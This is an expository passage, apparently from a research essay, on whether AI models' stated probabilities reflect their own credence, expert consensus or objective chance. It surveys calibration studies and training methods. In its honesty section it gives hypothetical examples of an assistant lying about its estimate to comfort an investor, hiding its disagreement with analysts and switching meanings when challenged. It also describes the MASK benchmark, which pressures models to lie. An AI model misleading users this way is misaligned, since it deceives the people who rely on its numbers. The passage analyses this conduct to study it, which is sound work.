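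They then tested how much of this came from the numerical probability alone. For the best models, that one answer had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses together. If the other responses put 90% of pairs in the right order, 40 points better than the 50% expected from guessing, the stated probability alone would be more than 36 points better, putting over 86% in the right order. In weaker models, the stated probability was a much poorer summary of the other responses, and the decisions were less consistent with one another.

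Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in different ways. A model might be told to vote against a player if the probability that the player is the werewolf is above one-third. Or it might be offered a bet that wins two points if the player is the werewolf and loses one if not. The bet is worth taking under exactly the same condition, since at a probability of one-third its expected gain is:

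(1/3) × 2 − (2/3) × 1 = 0

Weaker models often required a higher probability to act when the decision was described as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models Smolin and Wilder compare in this way, came closest to following the threshold it was given and showed little such difference. A model that says 60% but refuses a bet that would be favorable at that probability isn't necessarily misreporting its credence, because it might dislike risk. But a user couldn't easily predict its actions from its stated probability.

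This is the best evidence so far that a capable model's stated probability can reflect something that plays the role of a credence. It agrees with most of what Yamin and colleagues found in their medical tasks, where the models' decisions contained some information missing from their stated probabilities, though not much in the strongest models. Bryan Wilder worked on both studies. Yamin and colleagues also tested whether higher stated probabilities went with choices that made more sense if the patient was ill. They clearly did in nine of 16 combinations of model and task. In six, the data were compatible with this pattern but didn't establish it, and in one, Llama 4 Scout judging children with fever, the choices went against it.

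They also told the models that their probabilities would be judged by squared error, as in the Brier score. GPT-5's and DeepSeek R1's probabilities changed about as little as when the models were just asked again, while Llama 4 Scout's changed much more. The stable probabilities could mean that the models were already reporting their credences, or that being scored had no effect on them. Yamin and colleagues note that their tests also couldn't detect a sophisticated model that deliberately misreported its credences.

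### A shopper who doesn't know what it will buy

Sun and Zhang found a case where a model's stated probabilities did not match its choices. They had GPT-4o play a shopper who could choose Pampers diapers, Huggies diapers or neither. Huggies always cost 30 cents each, and Pampers cost between 25 and 40 cents. At each of the 16 prices, GPT-4o made the choice 1,000 times.

When Pampers cost less than Huggies, GPT-4o nearly always bought Pampers. At higher prices it generally bought them less often, and at 34 cents it bought them about half the time. Sun and Zhang then asked GPT-4o for the probability that it would choose each option in the same scenario. Its stated probability for Pampers stayed between 42% and 49% at every price. A user who relied on that number would have expected GPT-4o to choose Pampers less than half the time at 25 cents, when it almost always chose them.

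Sun and Zhang suggest that models may be unable to put the strength of their preferences into words, as people often are. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have read the probability that "you" would buy Pampers as the share of shoppers who would buy them, and just under half is a sensible guess for one of two leading brands. In that case, it gave something like a frequency in answer to a question about its own behavior. But it should still have lowered the figure as the price rose, so this can't be the whole explanation.

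The result doesn't directly contradict Smolin and Wilder's, because predicting one's own choice and judging whether a patient is ill are separate skills. GPT-4o is also much older than GPT-5.6 Terra. But the result does mean that an assistant's probability for its own future behavior, such as whether it will finish a task, needs separate testing.

A model's stated reasons can also fail to match its choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) had four families of models choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products and name the feature that mattered most. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four features, such as a drug's safety and efficacy. A simple statistical model fitted to earlier choices predicted 80% of new ones, so the choices were far from random. But the language models named the feature that the statistical model found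 most influential only 61% of the time.

Some of those mismatches may be errors in the statistical model, which got about a fifth of the choices wrong. Still, a stated probability could be a good guide to an AI model's decisions even if the reason given for it isn't.

### Probabilities that don't fit together

Credences that obey the rules of probability must be consistent with one another. For example, the probability that it will rain and be windy can't be higher than the probability that it will rain.

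Models' stated probabilities often break the rules of probability. Freedman and Toni cite their own 2025 study as evidence that models can't report credences that satisfy the basic axioms. Smolin and Wilder cite two more studies with similar findings, Zhu and Griffiths's *Incoherent probability judgments in large language models* (2024) and a 2026 paper by Chen and colleagues. In Yamin and colleagues' tests, the risk that models estimated for a whole group often didn't match the average of their estimates for its parts.

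This doesn't settle whether the models have credences, because people break the same rules. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make talk of beliefs useful. Yamin and colleagues also found that the models whose probabilities best fitted their decisions weren't necessarily the most coherent. A model's stated probability can therefore be a good guide to its decision about one patient and still conflict with the probability it states for another.

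The practical effect depends on how a user combines the numbers. It may be small for someone who acts on a single probability, but someone who asks for the chance of each step in a plan and multiplies the answers could get a result that conflicts with the model's estimate for the whole plan.

### One model, several credences

The phrase "the assistant's own credence" assumes that there is only one. Smolin and Wilder tested this assumption with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each area, the model wrote five separate pieces of reasoning without giving a number. It then gave five probabilities after each piece, for a total of 750 per model in each area.

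The model's probabilities for the same case were more alike when they followed the same reasoning than when they followed different reasoning. Typically, about half of the variation came from which reasoning the model happened to write. Two users could therefore ask the same model the same question and get 60% and 75%, and each number could accurately summarize what the model would go on to do in that conversation.

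In the same result, a probability stated in one conversation still helped predict decisions in another, which suggests that training gives the model's conversations similar starting points. We could say that the model has a rough credence and that each conversation develops its own version. A user who wants a single number could therefore ask in several fresh conversations and average the answers. Repeating the question in one conversation would leave the original reasoning in place and make the answers look more consistent than they are.

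### Why the studies point in different directions

Miao and Ungar found that stated confidence was nearly unrelated to an internal signal of accuracy, while Smolin and Wilder found that stated probabilities predicted most of a model's choices. The models probably explain much of the difference:

| Study | Models tested |
|---|---|
| Miao and Ungar | Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B |
| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | 15 models from the GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 and 3.1 series |
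| Yamin and colleagues | GPT-5, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Scout |
| Smolin and Wilder | Gemma 3 (three sizes), Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra |
| Sun and Zhang (stated probabilities) | GPT-4o |
| Freedman and Toni | GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B |

Miao and Ungar tested small, old models. Smolin and Wilder also found a weak connection in their smallest models but a strong one in their largest, so the two studies are consistent if stated probabilities become more meaningful as models improve. ConfidenceBench supports this pattern within most model families. But nobody has shown that the separation inside the small models disappears in large ones. Outside researchers can't run the same test on GPT-5.6 Terra because it requires access to the model's activations.

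The studies also compare the stated number with different things. A model's decisions could agree perfectly with its stated probabilities even if neither reflected useful information in its activations. The stated probabilities would then faithfully report the credence that guides the model's behavior but be less accurate than they could be.

The evidence favors treating a strong recent model's stated probability for a fact about the world as a rough credence. Users have much less reason to do so when the model is small or is making predictions about itself. None of these studies tested the newest models of late 2026, which may do better.

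### Settled questions and missing experts

Nearly all of this evidence comes from questions whose answers were already fixed. For example, the werewolf receives that role before the game starts, and even Smolin and Wilder's "forecasts" were about experiments that researchers had already run.

The objective chance that each answer was correct was therefore 0 or 1. Such questions are convenient for testing a model's credences, but they can't show whether it distinguishes its own uncertainty from randomness in the world.

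Like ConfidenceBench, much of the literature measures a model's confidence in its own answers. A model that is good at judging whether its answer is right may be poor at judging how likely an election result is. Forecasting contests test the probabilities models give to events, but they score them against outcomes and rarely test whether the model would act on them.

These studies barely test whether stated probabilities track expert consensus. None gave a model an expert estimate that differed from its own and then compared its stated probability with its decisions. Without such a conflict, a model that reports its own credence and one that repeats what experts usually say can pass the same tests. ForecastBench comes closer, because GPT-4.5's forecasts followed the market prices in its prompt almost exactly. If GPT-4.5 had also bet in line with those prices, the copied number would have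 been its credence in the sense that Smolin and Wilder test. If it had bet as though the market were wrong, it would have been reporting the market's estimate while acting on a different one.

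## Training and testing for one consistent meaning

A developer can influence what a model's "70%" means by choosing whether to train it on actual outcomes, known chances or expert forecasts. Training on outcomes and training on known chances nearly always lead a model to the same number, but training on expert forecasts can lead it to a different one.

### What each target teaches

Let x be the model's input, p the probability it states, and T the target that the developer compares p with. Under squared error, the average penalty over all cases with the same input is:

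E[(p − T)² | x] = (p − E[T | x])² + Var(T | x)

E[T | x] is the average target for input x, and Var(T | x) measures how much the targets vary around that average. The model controls only p, so it does best by stating the average target.

If the target is the outcome Y (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), the average is the event's probability given the input. If the target is a known chance C, the average is the same. Events with a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, so averaging the chances gives the same result as averaging the outcomes:

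E[C | x] = E[Y | x]

The exception is an input that reveals something about the result itself, such as a report that the coin landed heads.

If the target is an expert forecast F, the model learns E[F | x], the expected expert forecast for input x. This equals the other two only if the experts are right on average for that input. They might not be if they are biased or if the input includes something they didn't know.

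In the coin example, suppose the input shows two heads. In such cases, the next toss lands heads 76.5% of the time, so training on outcomes teaches the model to output 76.5%. The coin is of the 80% kind in 94.1% of these cases, and the known chances average 76.5%, so training on them has the same result. The experts saw only the first toss and say 68% in all these cases, so training on their forecasts teaches the model to output 68%. Although the experts are perfectly calibrated, a model trained on their forecasts learns to ignore the second toss.

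Outcomes are a noisier target than chances. In this example the variance is about 0.18 for outcomes and 0.02 for known chances, so a developer needs about nine times as many outcomes as known chances to estimate the average equally well. This is one reason to train on forecasts or market prices instead, even though they differ in meaning.

### GPT-3 and arithmetic

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) were the first to train a model to state calibrated confidence in words, in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*. They had GPT-3 answer many types of arithmetic question and measured its accuracy on each type. They then trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labeled with its accuracy on that type of question. If GPT-3 got 20% of two-digit multiplications right, even "10 × 10 = 100" would be labeled 20%. GPT-3 was therefore trained to state its average accuracy on a group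 of questions that the researchers had chosen.

The training questions all involved addition or subtraction, and GPT-3's median accuracy on them was 21%. One test used questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, and GPT-3's median accuracy on these was 65%. On this test, the trained model's stated confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, which was better than the 0.341 from always stating the constant that worked best in training. The model was still underconfident, as we might expect after training on harder questions. On multiplication and division questions, it did no better than the constant (0.155 against 0.153).

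### Rewards based on the Brier score

Most later work uses reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a numerical reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers like the ones that earned more. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs no more than a cautious one. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract a Brier penalty:

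reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the model's stated confidence. A right answer given with 70% confidence scores 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one scores −0.49.

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model does best by stating q = p. Its expected reward is then:

p − p(1 − p) = p²

This increases with p, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. Some proper scoring rules lack this property. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer that is 50% likely to be right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. The model would score higher by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which scores 0.

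Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on questions that require facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. Ordinary reinforcement learning gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy) of 0.37. The new reward gave 62.1% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.46 with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.21 with the new reward, so the improvement carried over only partly.

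Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that once the model has answered, the objective probability that the answer is right is either 0 or 1. The confidence they train is therefore closer to a credence than to an objective chance.

The same reward can be derived from users' decisions, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, show. Suppose a user wants an answer only if it is at least t likely to be right. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns −1, and no answer earns 2t − 1. At t = 0.7, withholding an answer earns 0.4, which is also the expected reward for giving an answer that is 70% likely to be right. If the system gives an answer whenever its stated confidence is at least t, averaging the reward over all values of t from 0 to 1 gives:

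2qc − q² = c − (q − c)²

Damani and colleagues use this reward. It trains the model to state a probability that helps both cautious users and those more willing to take risks decide whether to rely on an answer, which is much of what a credence is for.

Wu and colleagues first tried telling the model the user's threshold and rewarding it for answering or declining accordingly, but how often it declined barely changed with the threshold. Training a model to state its confidence worked much better. On difficult competition mathematics, they used a separate rule to withhold answers based on their 4-billion-parameter model's stated confidence. This improved the ratio of right to wrong answers by 0.806 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. Because the model didn't decide which answers to withhold, the result doesn't show that it would act on its stated confidence.

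### How training on outcomes can fail

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method, has a model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) found in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* that this division makes models overconfident about chance events.

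They made up 10,000 yes-or-no questions in 20 categories, gave each category a hidden chance of "yes", and trained a very simple model on the outcomes alone. With the division, the model gave 1% or 99% for every category, and its calibration error was 0.239. Without it, the model learned the hidden chances almost perfectly, and the error was 0.002. This shows that a model can learn the chances behind outcomes from the outcomes alone. The result was similar when the language model Qwen3-4B was trained on real data from gene experiments, with a calibration error of 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it.

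Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, derive a formula for what the division teaches instead. For a yes-or-no question whose correct probability is r, the model moves toward approximately:

(r / σ₁) / (r / σ₁ + (1 − r) / σ₀)

σ₁ is how much the rewards vary within the group if the outcome is yes, and σ₀ is how much they vary if it is no. Suppose the correct probability is 70% and the model's answers cluster closely around 70%. Under the Brier score, the rewards then vary about 7/3 times as much after a no as after a yes, so the formula gives:

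(0.7 / 3) / (0.7 / 3 + 0.3 / 7) ≈ 0.845

Training therefore pushes the model toward 84.5%. Once its answers cluster there, the same calculation gives about 93%, and further rounds push the answers toward certainty. A developer could choose a proper scoring rule, intend the number to be a credence, and still train the model to exaggerate its confidence.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three reasoning models (models that write out a chain of thought before answering) stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. This is a problem for training because reinforcement learning can only reward numbers that a model outputs. If a model outputs "95%" nearly every time, it has almost no chance to learn that "40%" would get a higher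 reward.

After training with Damani and colleagues' reward, Qwen3-8B still stated mostly high numbers. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Its calibration error had fallen during training, but it had not become better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

Wang and colleagues fix this by training the model on a wider range of numbers before reinforcement learning starts:

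1. The model answers each question 50 times, and the researchers calculate its success rate.
2. They label each answer with the average of that success rate and either 1 (if the answer is right) or 0 (if it is wrong).
3. They select equal numbers of answers for each confidence label, so that the model practices low numbers as well as high ones.
4. They train it to reproduce the confidence labels for all the answers, but the reasoning only for right ones, so that it doesn't learn to copy mistakes.

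If the success rate is 60%, right answers have the label 80% and wrong ones 30%. The average label is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60, the same as the success rate. But if the model can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, these labels train it to output 80% for a right answer when it should output 100%. The later reinforcement learning can correct this, since it scores each answer against the outcome. The extra step reduced calibration error from 14.5% to 8.6% on mathematics and from 31.2% to 18.2% on other subjects, with slightly higher accuracy. It also helped with the four other reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried.

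### Training on agreement among answers

Training can also make a model's stated confidence match how often it gives the same answer. Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, do this without using the right answers. They draw ten answers from the model for each of 5,654 questions. They calculate what share of the other answers are compatible with each answer, and add a matching phrase to it, such as "likely" for 55% to 70%. They then train the model on its answers with these phrases included.

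A score measures how closely the model's wording matches its agreement rate, which is how often its other answers to the same question agree with the one it gave. A score of 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. For the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, the score rose from 0.52 to 0.78 after training, while accuracy fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. The trained model can name someone as a film's director and add that this is "unlikely", because its other answers would usually name someone else.

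This method's training target is the average agreement for a given answer, rather than an outcome or an expert forecast. If a model makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, the method teaches it to say "certain". Someone who thinks agreement among answers reveals a credence could still call that an accurate report of a mistaken belief, but it would mislead a user who reads "certain" as the probability that the answer is right.

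*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tested a related method on Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, with a preregistered procedure and conditions for success. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. The confidence label ranged from 5% if none of the ten answers was right to 95% if all were. Because the label depends on the number of right answers, it is closer to Lin and colleagues' accuracy labels than to a measure of agreement among the answers.

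The registered procedure kept only the 1,107 questions on which the model's most common answer was right, and it failed. Before training, the model gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one 55.4% of the time, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%. After training, this figure fell to 50.9%, and the model's accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. The selection removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to say 95% about everything.

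Cacioli then trained the model on all 2,000 questions, which was not part of the plan, and the figure rose to 77.4%, compared with 50.1% when the labels were shuffled at random. But the model trained on the real labels almost always said either "5%" or "95%". Its answers were right 22% of the time when it said "5%" and 77% of the time when it said "95%".

One likely reason is that this kind of training rewards a model for reproducing labels, not for minimizing squared error. Suppose that, among questions the model can't tell apart, 70% have the label "95%" and 30% have the label "5%". Minimizing squared error would lead the model to give the average, 68%, whereas a model that gives the most probable label would answer "95%" every time.

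Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, try to make agreement among a model's answers a better guide to accuracy. Their reward favors right answers that agree with the model's other answers, and wrong answers that disagree with them. They calculate the model's confidence from how varied its answers are, instead of asking it for a number. For Llama-3.1-8B, this measure had an average calibration error of 0.108 across four sets of questions, compared with 0.163 for confidence stated after training with Damani and colleagues' reward. They also found that Llama trained with that reward could state different levels of confidence when it gave the same answer in different words.

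### Forecasters trained on outcomes or prices

The choice between outcomes and expert forecasts matters most for predictions about the world. Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model, on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. At several dates for each event, the model searched news from before that date, read articles, and stated a probability for each possible outcome. The researchers scored every forecast against what happened.

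After training, the model's Brier score improved from 0.731 to 0.626 on one set of later events and from 0.612 to 0.528 on another. These questions can have more than two outcomes, and the scores run from 0 to 2. Ye and colleagues divide the remaining error into an information gap, which arises when the model misses available evidence, and a reporting gap, which arises when it states something other than what its evidence supports. The ideal report is the probability given the evidence the model has gathered, which is nearly the definition of a credence. Training improved both the search and the reporting.

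In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) also trained a model on Polymarket outcomes, using a Brier reward. Its calibration improved by 30% to 40%, while its searches fell from 3.8 to 2.25 per forecast. The model scored 0.254 on a variant of the Brier score and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.256, a negligible difference on 265 questions.

In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, Levy (2025) argues for training on market prices instead. Levy first simulated the problem with school mathematics questions whose answers were between 25 and 75. One copy of a small model was trained on the answers, as if they were known chances. Another was trained on either 0 or 100, drawn at random, with the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. After 512 examples, the first copy gave the original answer about 75% of the time and the second about 65%. A third copy,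 rewarded only for using the right format, did so 67.5% of the time, so training on random outcomes usually did more harm than good.

Levy then trained small models on the prices of Polymarket's 512 busiest markets. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, came to match those prices better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. The comparison measured closeness to market prices rather than outcomes, so it shows that the model learned to predict a kind of consensus, not necessarily events. Levy treats the prices as the best available approximation to the true chances, so the model's "70%" could be described as its own forecast, the market's view or an estimate of chance.

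When Levy trained on real outcomes, the models settled on 50% for every question. In a note added in October 2026, Levy regrets using GRPO with the division that Bereket and Leskovec criticize, and says this weakens the results from training on outcomes. Ye and colleagues left the division out, and their model did learn from outcomes.

Market prices have their own errors, and Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, mention thin trading, herding and participants' mistakes. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) adds that it is hard for a model trained only on market predictions to outperform them, and recommends training on outcomes too. It describes earlier work by Halawi and colleagues that combined market predictions with outcomes. If the market stood at 60% and the event happened, they treated forecasts between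 60% and 75% as correct.

Combining targets can produce a number that doesn't have any of the three meanings. Suppose experts say 80% about events that happen 60% of the time. If a developer trains on the average of the expert forecast and the outcome, the model learns:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.70

This 70% matches neither the experts' view nor the best estimate of what will happen. The developer could avoid this by giving the model the experts' 80% as an input and training it on outcomes alone, which would teach it to answer 60%. *Advancing Event Forecasting* also lists market predictions as a possible input.

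An assistant that needs to report several kinds of probability could learn each from a separate target. The developer could train it on survey results for questions about what analysts think, and on outcomes for questions about its own estimate. The wording of the question is part of the model's input, so the model can learn a different average for each wording. But if the prompts are all worded alike and the target depends on the subject, the model may learn to report the market's probability on elections and its own estimate on medicine, and users would see the same sentence in both cases.

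### What calibration leaves out

Lin and colleagues warned in 2022 that a model can be well calibrated by "simply imitating a calibrated individual" whose beliefs it doesn't share. It can also be well calibrated by copying a well-calibrated panel of experts, so calibration tests can't distinguish a model that repeats the panel's 70% from one that reaches 70% from the evidence.

"Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" tests GPT-3 on arithmetic, partly to make it harder for the model to imitate human confidence. GPT-3 was much worse than people at multiplication, so copying their confidence would have made it overconfident. According to the paper, a model that is well calibrated on varied questions is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence.

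The experiment in "Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words" is good evidence that GPT-3 wasn't copying the confidence people express, but it doesn't settle what the model's number means. GPT-3 learned its confidence from a record of its own accuracy, and it could have learned which kinds of question go with which label without consulting anything like a belief. The paper does report that simple cues, such as the size of the numbers in a question, couldn't explain the results.

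If a model had a better Brier score than the experts, that would rule out pure copying. For this reason, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proposes measuring a model's advantage over the human crowd. But a model without an advantage may still be reporting its own credence, as with GPT-4.5 and the market prices in its prompt.

### Tests that could separate the meanings

To find out what a number means, we need cases where the meanings give different answers:

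| Test | Own credence | Expert consensus | Objective chance | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts say 80% about events that happen 60% of the time | 60% | 80% | 60% on average | Proposal |
| The model knows that a fair coin landed heads | Near 100% | 50% if the experts haven't heard | 50% just before the toss | Proposal |
| The same question in different words | No change | No change | No change | Researchers have run versions |

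For the first test, a researcher could show the model a panel's record on 50 past questions. The panel said 80% each time, and 30 of the 50 events happened. The panel now says 80% about a new question of the same kind, and the researcher asks the model for "the probability". An answer of 80% suggests that the model is reporting the panel's consensus, while an answer near 60% suggests that it has corrected for the panel's record.

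The model might also answer 80% because it trusts the panel and has adopted the panel's estimate. To check, the researcher could start a separate conversation with the same information and offer the model a bet that costs 70 cents and pays a dollar if the event happens. A model with a credence of 80% should buy it, and one with a credence of 60% should refuse. A model that says 80% but refuses the bet is probably reporting the panel's view, unless it dislikes risk. To help check for risk aversion, the researcher could also offer the opposite bet, which costs 30 cents and pays a dollar if the event doesn't happen. A model with a credence of 60% should buy that one.

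The closest published results come from forecasting contests. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models gave probabilities close to the market prices in their prompts, though some avoided numbers near certainty. This doesn't show whether the models were reporting their own credence or the consensus, because a sensible forecaster's own credence would also be close to an accurate price. The forecasting system in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* lets researchers show or hide the crowd's estimate, and they could adapt it for this test by showing an estimate with a known bias.

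The first test can't distinguish credence from chance, because someone who knows only the panel's record should give 60% for both. Under the Principal Principle, a rational credence equals the expected chance unless the believer has evidence about the result itself, which the second test provides.

A researcher could tell a model that someone tossed a fair coin and that it landed heads. The model should be nearly certain that the coin landed heads, but should still give 50% as the chance of heads just before the toss. If the researcher hides the result, the model's credence in heads should be 50%, even though the chance is by then either 0% or 100%. A model that answers 50% in every case may be repeating a fact about fair coins. If it answers that the chance before the toss was 100%, it is confusing that chance with its current credence.

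A capable model might pass the test easily because its training data covers the distinction. Passing would then show that it can use the words correctly when asked, but not what its percentages mean when it gives them unprompted. The test should therefore also include questions that don't mention chance or belief, and examples less familiar than coins. For instance, testers could give the model a report that forecasters gave rain a 30% chance yesterday and that it rained, then ask for a summary for someone planning a trip there.

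Li and colleagues have already tested some changes of wording. In one part of their study of coins with an unknown bias, they asked for the probability that the next toss would be heads, the best estimate of the number of heads in the next 100 tosses, and the expected number. A model with the same evidence should give equivalent answers to all three questions, whether it is reporting its credence or the expected chance.

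Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, tested whether models' probabilities stay the same when only the wording changes and move when the evidence does, as they should. Dixon used simulated cases in which the correct probability was known, and estimated each model's probability from how likely it was to write various phrases. For example, a model might give "urgent review" a probability of 45% and "immediate escalation" 15%. After a rewording, these could become 20% and 40%. If the two phrases mean the same thing, the probability of that meaning is still 60%.

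In two models, the resulting estimates were largely stable under paraphrase and responded appropriately to changed evidence, though the order of the evidence still affected them. They were also more accurate than the percentages the models wrote when asked. The percentage a user sees may therefore be less stable than these estimates.

Some changes of wording should change the answer, because they request a different kind of probability. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) prompts models for "your best probability estimate", while Levy asks for "a probability forecast". Neither prompt requests the experts' view. Researchers could put the same questions to a model in separate conversations, asking for its own estimate, the experts' view, the objective chance, or just "the probability". They would need questions on which the first three answers differ. If the model's answer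 for "the probability" matched its own estimate on elections but the experts' view on medicine, it would not be using the phrase with one consistent meaning, even if it was well calibrated on both topics.

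## When mixing the meanings is dishonest

An assistant that uses "the probability" to mean its own estimate on elections and the experts' view on medicine is inconsistent and may mislead people, but it isn't necessarily lying. Dishonesty usually involves saying something you don't believe or trying to leave someone with a false impression. An assistant can be dishonest with a stated probability in at least four ways.

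### Four ways to mislead with "70%"

Suppose a user is thinking of buying shares in a drug company. A regulator will soon decide whether to approve the company's main drug, and she wants the shares only if approval is more than 60% likely.

The assistant can state a number it doesn't believe. The user says she has already bought the shares and can't sleep. The assistant's credence that the drug will be approved is 50%, but it tells her, "I'd say 70%." She asks whether it is just being kind. "No," it replies, "that's my real estimate." Both replies are lies, even if every analyst says 70% and the regulator later approves the drug.

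Mixing the meanings can mislead a user about where a number came from, even when the assistant reports the number correctly. Suppose the assistant looks up a prediction market, sees a price of 70%, does nothing else and says, "I think 70%." The user, who has also seen the market, asks, "Did you work that out separately?" The assistant says, "Yes, and I got the same number." The price is 70%, and the assistant may believe 70% because it trusts the market. But the user now thinks there are two estimates when there is only one. If she starts at 50% and treats them as independent, she multiplies the odds by 7/3 twice and ends up at about 84%.

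An assistant can mislead a user by leaving out its own disagreement with the experts. Suppose analysts' forecasts average 70%, but the assistant has read a trial result that came out after them, and its own credence is 50%. It tells the user, "There is a 70% chance." When she asks where that comes from, it answers, "That's the latest analyst average." The answer is accurate, but she doesn't learn that the assistant thinks the analysts are wrong, and she buys shares she wouldn't have bought at 50%.

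An assistant can also switch meanings when challenged. Suppose it says, "I'd say 70%," and the user objects that the drug missed its target in the main trial and asks how it got such a high number. The assistant replies, "That is only what the experts say." If 70% was the assistant's own estimate, the second answer was false, and if it was only the experts' figure, the first answer was misleading.

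Changing a number when challenged is different from changing what the number means. If the assistant hadn't known about the trial, it could reasonably say, "I missed that, and I'd now put it at 50%." It would still be reporting its own credence, and admitting that the earlier figure was too high.

Switching meanings after the outcome is known also makes the assistant's track record misleading. If events it puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, its average Brier score is 0.21. Suppose it says the 70% was its own credence when the event happens and expert consensus when it doesn't. Only the successful forecasts then count toward its record, and its average score improves to 0.09.

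### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (2021), a paper by Owain Evans and colleagues, calls an AI system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods and honest if it avoids asserting what it doesn't believe. An assistant that has learned the wrong date for a battle and repeats it is honest but not truthful. If it instead gave the right date, believing it to be wrong and meaning to deceive, it would be dishonest and only accidentally truthful.

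Evans and colleagues focus on truthfulness because outsiders can judge it without knowing what a system believes. They propose that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods", statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this.

Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic use "honest" more broadly in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). Their honest assistant gives accurate information, is well calibrated, and doesn't mislead people about how uncertain it is. It is also honest about its own capabilities and knowledge, so imitating a humble expert isn't enough. This definition combines truthfulness with honesty in the narrower sense, which is convenient as a training goal but makes it harder to say what has gone wrong when an assistant gives a misleading 70%.

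With the narrower definitions, the two standards apply differently to each meaning of a stated probability:

| What "70%" reports | Truthful if | Honest if |
|---|---|---|
| Own credence | The assistant's credence is 70% | The assistant believes that its credence is 70% |
| Expert consensus | The experts' average is 70% | The assistant believes that their average is 70% |
| Objective chance | The chance is 70% | The assistant believes that the chance is 70% |

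For a credence, the two standards nearly coincide, since a speaker who sincerely reports a credence is usually right about it. They differ when a model is mistaken about itself, as GPT-4o may have been about which diapers it would buy. Neither standard depends on whether the event happens. If an assistant sincerely says "I'd say 70%" when asked whether a drug will be approved, and the regulator then rejects it, the assistant hasn't said anything false.

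An assistant can easily be honest but wrong about a consensus. For example, it might remember last year's survey and say "analysts average 70%" when the average is now 55%. If it could have looked the figure up, it is also negligent. Its own opinion of the drug doesn't affect whether the statement is true.

Suppose the assistant says "there is a 50% chance of heads" about the untossed coin from the bag. If it means its own credence, the sentence is true and honest, but if it means the coin's objective chance, it is asserting something it knows to be false. To report the objective chance, it would have to say "80% or 20%, and I can't tell which."

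The negligence standard works best for claims about consensus, which outsiders can look up. It is little help in judging "I'd say 70%", because outsiders can't tell whether that is false without knowing what the assistant believes.

### Benchmarks that separate the two

Older tests with "truthful" in the name mostly measure whether a model's answers are right. TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published in 2021, has 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. The best model at the time answered 58% of them truthfully, compared with 94% for people. A model that sincerely believed a misconception would fail, so the score is weak evidence of whether a model lies.

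Richard Ren and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from accuracy in *The MASK Benchmark*. They put a model in situations that give it a reason to lie. In one, it handles public relations for the Fyre Festival, a 2017 event whose founder went to prison for fraud, and has to answer a question about whether customers were cheated. In separate conversations without that pressure, they ask the model several times what is true. If its neutral answers are consistent, they count as its belief, and a statement under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answers with the facts.

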